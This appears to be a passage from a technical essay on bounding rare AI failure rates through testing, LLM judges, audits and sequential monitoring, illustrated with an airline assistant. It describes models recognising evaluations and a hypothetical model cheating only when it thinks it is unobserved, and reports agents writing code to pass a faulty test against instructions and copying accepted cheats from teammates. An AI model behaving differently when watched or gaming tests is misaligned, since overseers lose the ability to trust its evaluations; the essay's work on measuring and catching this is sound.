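A language model can respond to signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts across six groups of traditional tests. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

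That experiment shows what the model can detect when asked. The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for mentions of being evaluated. They found them in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, but in 26.8% of tests for scheming, which check whether a model secretly pursues its own aims. A monitor also judged that such thoughts influenced the model's decisions more often in these tests than in replayed conversations.

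Suppose a model cheats in 1% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test tasks, it cheats in 1 of 10,000 tests and has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 without cheating. If it does, the testers report an upper bound of 0.1% on its cheating rate. In real use, where it mistakes about 5% of tasks for tests, it cheats in 0.95% of tasks, more than nine times the bound. The calculation is correct for the test tasks, but it doesn't carry over to real use because the test inputs contain signs of testing that real inputs lack.

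Replayed conversations largely remove these signs, so they are a better basis for a bound than handwritten scenarios. The similar rates of recognition are encouraging, but they are averages over all replies, so a model could still recognise the replay in the few conversations that matter most, for example because a simulated tool responds oddly.

### Agents that see each other's work

In a team of agents, each agent's output can become part of the others' input. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, or it could cheat, against the instructions, by writing code to satisfy that test.

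Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in a team could read a record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of these agents, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, compared with 94% when it contained a cheat marked as accepted. Vaid found the effect in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

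A bound from testing agents alone therefore doesn't hold for a team, even with the same model and instructions. If 10% of the agents in a company saw an accepted cheat and the rest saw only honest work, the overall cheating rate would be 0.1 × 94% + 0.9 × 4%, or 13%. The 10% can also grow, because each new cheat that the system accepts can appear in the records that other agents read.

Rejecting the cheats reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record. This may be because even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to cheat.

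Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours, and one agent in each network cheated on purpose. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The experiments used only programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. They therefore don't show how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary work.

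The safe choice is to count a run of the whole network as a single test, as with replies from one conversation. If 12 independent networks all ran without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the share of networks with a failure would be 22%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 networks without a failure, or about 77,000 agents.

### Attackers

The airline can learn the habits of customers in a new country and sample from them, but an attacker changes the inputs in response to the system, so no fixed distribution describes those inputs. Each possible strategy produces its own distribution, and the owner would need to bound the failure rate for the worst one. Wu and colleagues' result is of little help because nobody can list the strategies, and undiscovered ones may produce inputs that overlap with none of the tests.

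People will also reuse any attack that works. Suppose a message produces a false promise half the time. If customers send it to the assistant 1,000 times a day, the assistant will make about 500 false promises a day. With 10 million ordinary uses a day, a bound of 1 in a million allowed for only ten.

Testers can still measure how well the system resists an attack that they specify completely. For example, they could write a program that makes up to 200 attempts and adapts each one to the previous reply. Each complete series of attempts counts as one test. If 300 independent series all fail to break the system, the testers can be 95% confident that this program succeeds in at most 1% of series. A cleverer program, or the same one with 20,000 attempts, could succeed much more often.

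### When nearly every flag is false

Wrong labels can invalidate a bound even if the inputs are a perfect sample of real use. Suppose the airline's assistant makes a false promise in 1 of 100,000 replies. An automatic judge catches 90% of false promises and wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies. Ten million replies contain 100 false promises, of which the judge flags 90. It also flags about 10,000 good replies, so 99% of its flags are false.

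Let r be the share of failures that the judge catches and f the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. A flag is either a correctly caught failure or a false alarm, so the share of all outputs that it flags is

a = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (a − f)/(r − f).

W. J. Rogan and B. Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where rare diseases cause the same problem. In the example, a is 0.00100899, and the formula returns exactly 0.00001. But the formula subtracts two almost equal numbers, so a small error in f has a large effect. If the testers use 0.00098 for f instead of 0.001, their estimate of θ is more than three times the true value, and if they use 0.00102, it is negative.

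To learn f, people have to check a sample of the judge's labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate how the uncertainty adds up. If the judge labels n outputs, and people also check the judge on m₀ good outputs and m₁ failures, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁]/(r − f)².

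The first term shrinks as the judge labels more outputs, which is cheap. The second term, which dominates when failures are rare, shrinks only as people label more good outputs. Estimating f = 0.001 to within 2% of its value takes about 2.5 million human labels.

Lee and colleagues also ask whether people should ignore the judge and label a random sample instead. When failures are rare and the judge catches 90% of them, their condition for preferring the judge reduces to roughly f < 0.72θ. To meet it, the airline's judge would have to flag fewer than about 7 in a million good replies, but it flags 1,000 in a million. Even at ordinary failure rates, none of the seven judges tested on a chatbot comparison met the condition, although one did on an easier benchmark.

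### What the correction methods need

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a test of whether the failure rate is below a limit. It raises the limit to allow for false flags, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about r and f. A system passes if the judge flags a smaller share of its outputs than the adjusted limit. In the paper's main illustration, the limit is a failure rate of 25%, and the testers have 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels.

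With a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 replies, the same test is impractical for the airline. Even if the assistant never fails and the judge has labelled an unlimited number of replies, the assistant has less than a 50% chance of passing unless people have checked the judge on at least 33 million good replies. If people labelled the assistant's replies directly, 300,000 without a failure would be enough.

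*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with many judge labels and adds limits on how bad the judge can be. These limits help most when they are narrow compared with the failure rate. If the airline knew only that f lies between 0.0005 and 0.0015, the flagged share would be consistent with any θ from zero to about 57 in 100,000. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares several correction methods in simulations, but with rates between 10% and 90%, so its results provide little evidence about rare failures.

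A simpler approach is to have people check every flag. In 300,000 replies, the airline's judge wrongly flags about 300. If people find that all the flags are false, the rate of failures that the judge would catch is at most 1 in 100,000. If the judge catches at least 90% of all failures, θ is at most 1.1 in 100,000. This takes about 300 human labels instead of 300,000, and the testers don't need to know f.

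They do need to know r, the share of failures that the judge catches. If the judge caught all of 29 randomly chosen failures, they could be 95% confident that r is at least 90%. Combined with the 95% bound on θ, this leaves up to a 10% chance that at least one of the two bounds is wrong. But to find 29 failures at random, they would have to label about 2.9 million replies by hand. They can't use failures that the judge found, because it caught all of those.

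*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) shows how hard it is to measure what share of violations an automatic scanner catches. The researchers wanted 100 confirmed violations for this measurement. They had trouble finding that many, even though they picked half of the transcripts for human review from those the scanner had flagged, so the scanner's catch rate remained very uncertain.

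The airline's testers could write false promises, or produce them with an altered model, and see how many the judge catches. They would then have to assume that the judge catches the same share of those the deployed system makes. Lee and colleagues' correction requires the same assumption. The checked sample can contain a much larger share of failures than real use does, as long as the judge is equally likely to catch a failure in either. This may not hold for a new model, which could fail in new ways that the judge misses.

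Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the 300 false flags, they report three false promises that never happened, as many as the 300,000 replies would be expected to contain if θ were 1 in 100,000. Having a second person check every confirmed failure takes little work and removes most such errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for known human error rates. It assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the judge's, given whether the output was a failure, but an ambiguous reply could easily mislead both.

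### Audits after release

After release, the airline can draw random samples from the real distribution, including any new requests and attacks. If people label 1,000 randomly chosen replies a day and find no failures in 30 days, they can say with 95% confidence that the average failure rate over that month was at most 1 in 10,000. This bound applies only to that month, and the rate may change later.

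An audit of 1,000 out of every 10 million replies covers 1 in 10,000, so on average about 10,000 failures occur before the audit finds one, however rare failures are. That takes about a day if the assistant fails 10,000 times a day, and about 100 days if it fails 100 times a day.

Testers can do better by auditing risky replies more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest makes a daily estimate of the share of views that go to forbidden content. An existing safety model gives each item a risk score, and items with higher scores and more views are more likely to be selected. The estimate then gives less weight to items that were more likely to be selected. A small constant in the formula gives every item some chance of selection, so low risk scores can't exclude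 a whole category from sampling.

If the airline used 900 of its 1,000 daily audits on the 10% of replies that mention refunds, about 1,100 failures in those replies would occur before the audit found one, instead of 10,000. For failures in the other replies, the number would rise to 90,000.

Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Dobi and colleagues note that if 0.1% of views violate a policy and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. They therefore choose instructions that keep false flags low, even if the model misses a few more violations. As a rule of thumb, they apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-flag rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate. The false-flag rate of the airline's judge is 99% of the measured rate.

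Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times. A kind with a rate of 0.00286% would occur 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The chance of missing at least one of ten such kinds is therefore at most 5%. The audit found nothing new, which under these assumptions gives 95% confidence that no new kind had a rate of 0.00286% or higher.

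### Looking at the results every day

Operators look at results daily and act when something seems wrong, rather than waiting for a planned audit to end. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that an ordinary 95% interval is valid for a sample size fixed beforehand. If someone recomputes the interval after every observation and continues for long enough, it will almost certainly exclude the true rate at some point.

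A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives a new interval after each observation, and the probability that any of these intervals ever misses the true rate is at most 5%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) states that the interval is therefore still valid if an operator chooses to stop at any time, for any reason.

Some confidence sequences are much too wide for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one that extends

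√(log(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n))

on either side of the observed failure fraction after n outputs, where δ is the permitted chance of error. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 outputs without a failure, it rules out rates above 1.8%. The fixed-size bound for the same result is 0.03%. The formula allows for as much random variation as there would be at a failure rate of 50%, and rare failures vary far less.

The betting method that Li and colleagues use for new kinds of failure can be much tighter, and Ville's inequality keeps it valid however often anyone checks the results. To show that θ is below 1 in 10,000, the airline starts with one unit of imaginary money, multiplies it by about 1.00005 after each good reply, and halves it after each failure. Reaching the required 20 units takes about 60,000 audited replies if none fails, and about 14,000 more for each failure. A test with a fixed sample size takes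 30,000 replies, but it can't show that θ is below 1 in 10,000 if even one of them fails.

The same method can warn that the failure rate has risen. Suppose the airline accepts a rate of 1 in 100,000 and wants to detect a tenfold increase. The airline multiplies the money by 10 after each failure and by about 0.99991 after each good reply, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20 units. If the rate stays acceptable, the chance of this ever happening is again at most 5%. Two failures among the first 17,800 audited replies trigger the alarm, but one failure alone never does.

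This alarm becomes slow after a long period without failures. After 100,000 good replies, the money has fallen to about 0.0001 units, and it then takes six failures to reach 20. The airline can avoid this by dividing its starting money among 52 accounts and opening one each week. Three failures in quick succession are then enough to reach 20, because the newest accounts have lost little.

Operators can also monitor a single conversation as it happens. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method called E-valuator, in which a checking program scores the output after each step. The method calculates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a conversation that ends badly than in one that ends well, and raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α. At most a fraction α of conversations that end well will ever trigger an alarm. This guarantee is exact only if the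 operator knows how the scores are distributed in both kinds of conversation, and estimating the distributions from past conversations weakens it.

For a large service, α has to be very small. With 10 million good conversations a day, α = 0.05 allows up to 500,000 false alarms a day. Reducing that limit to 1,000 means waiting until the ratio reaches 10,000, and the assistant may already have made the promise by then.
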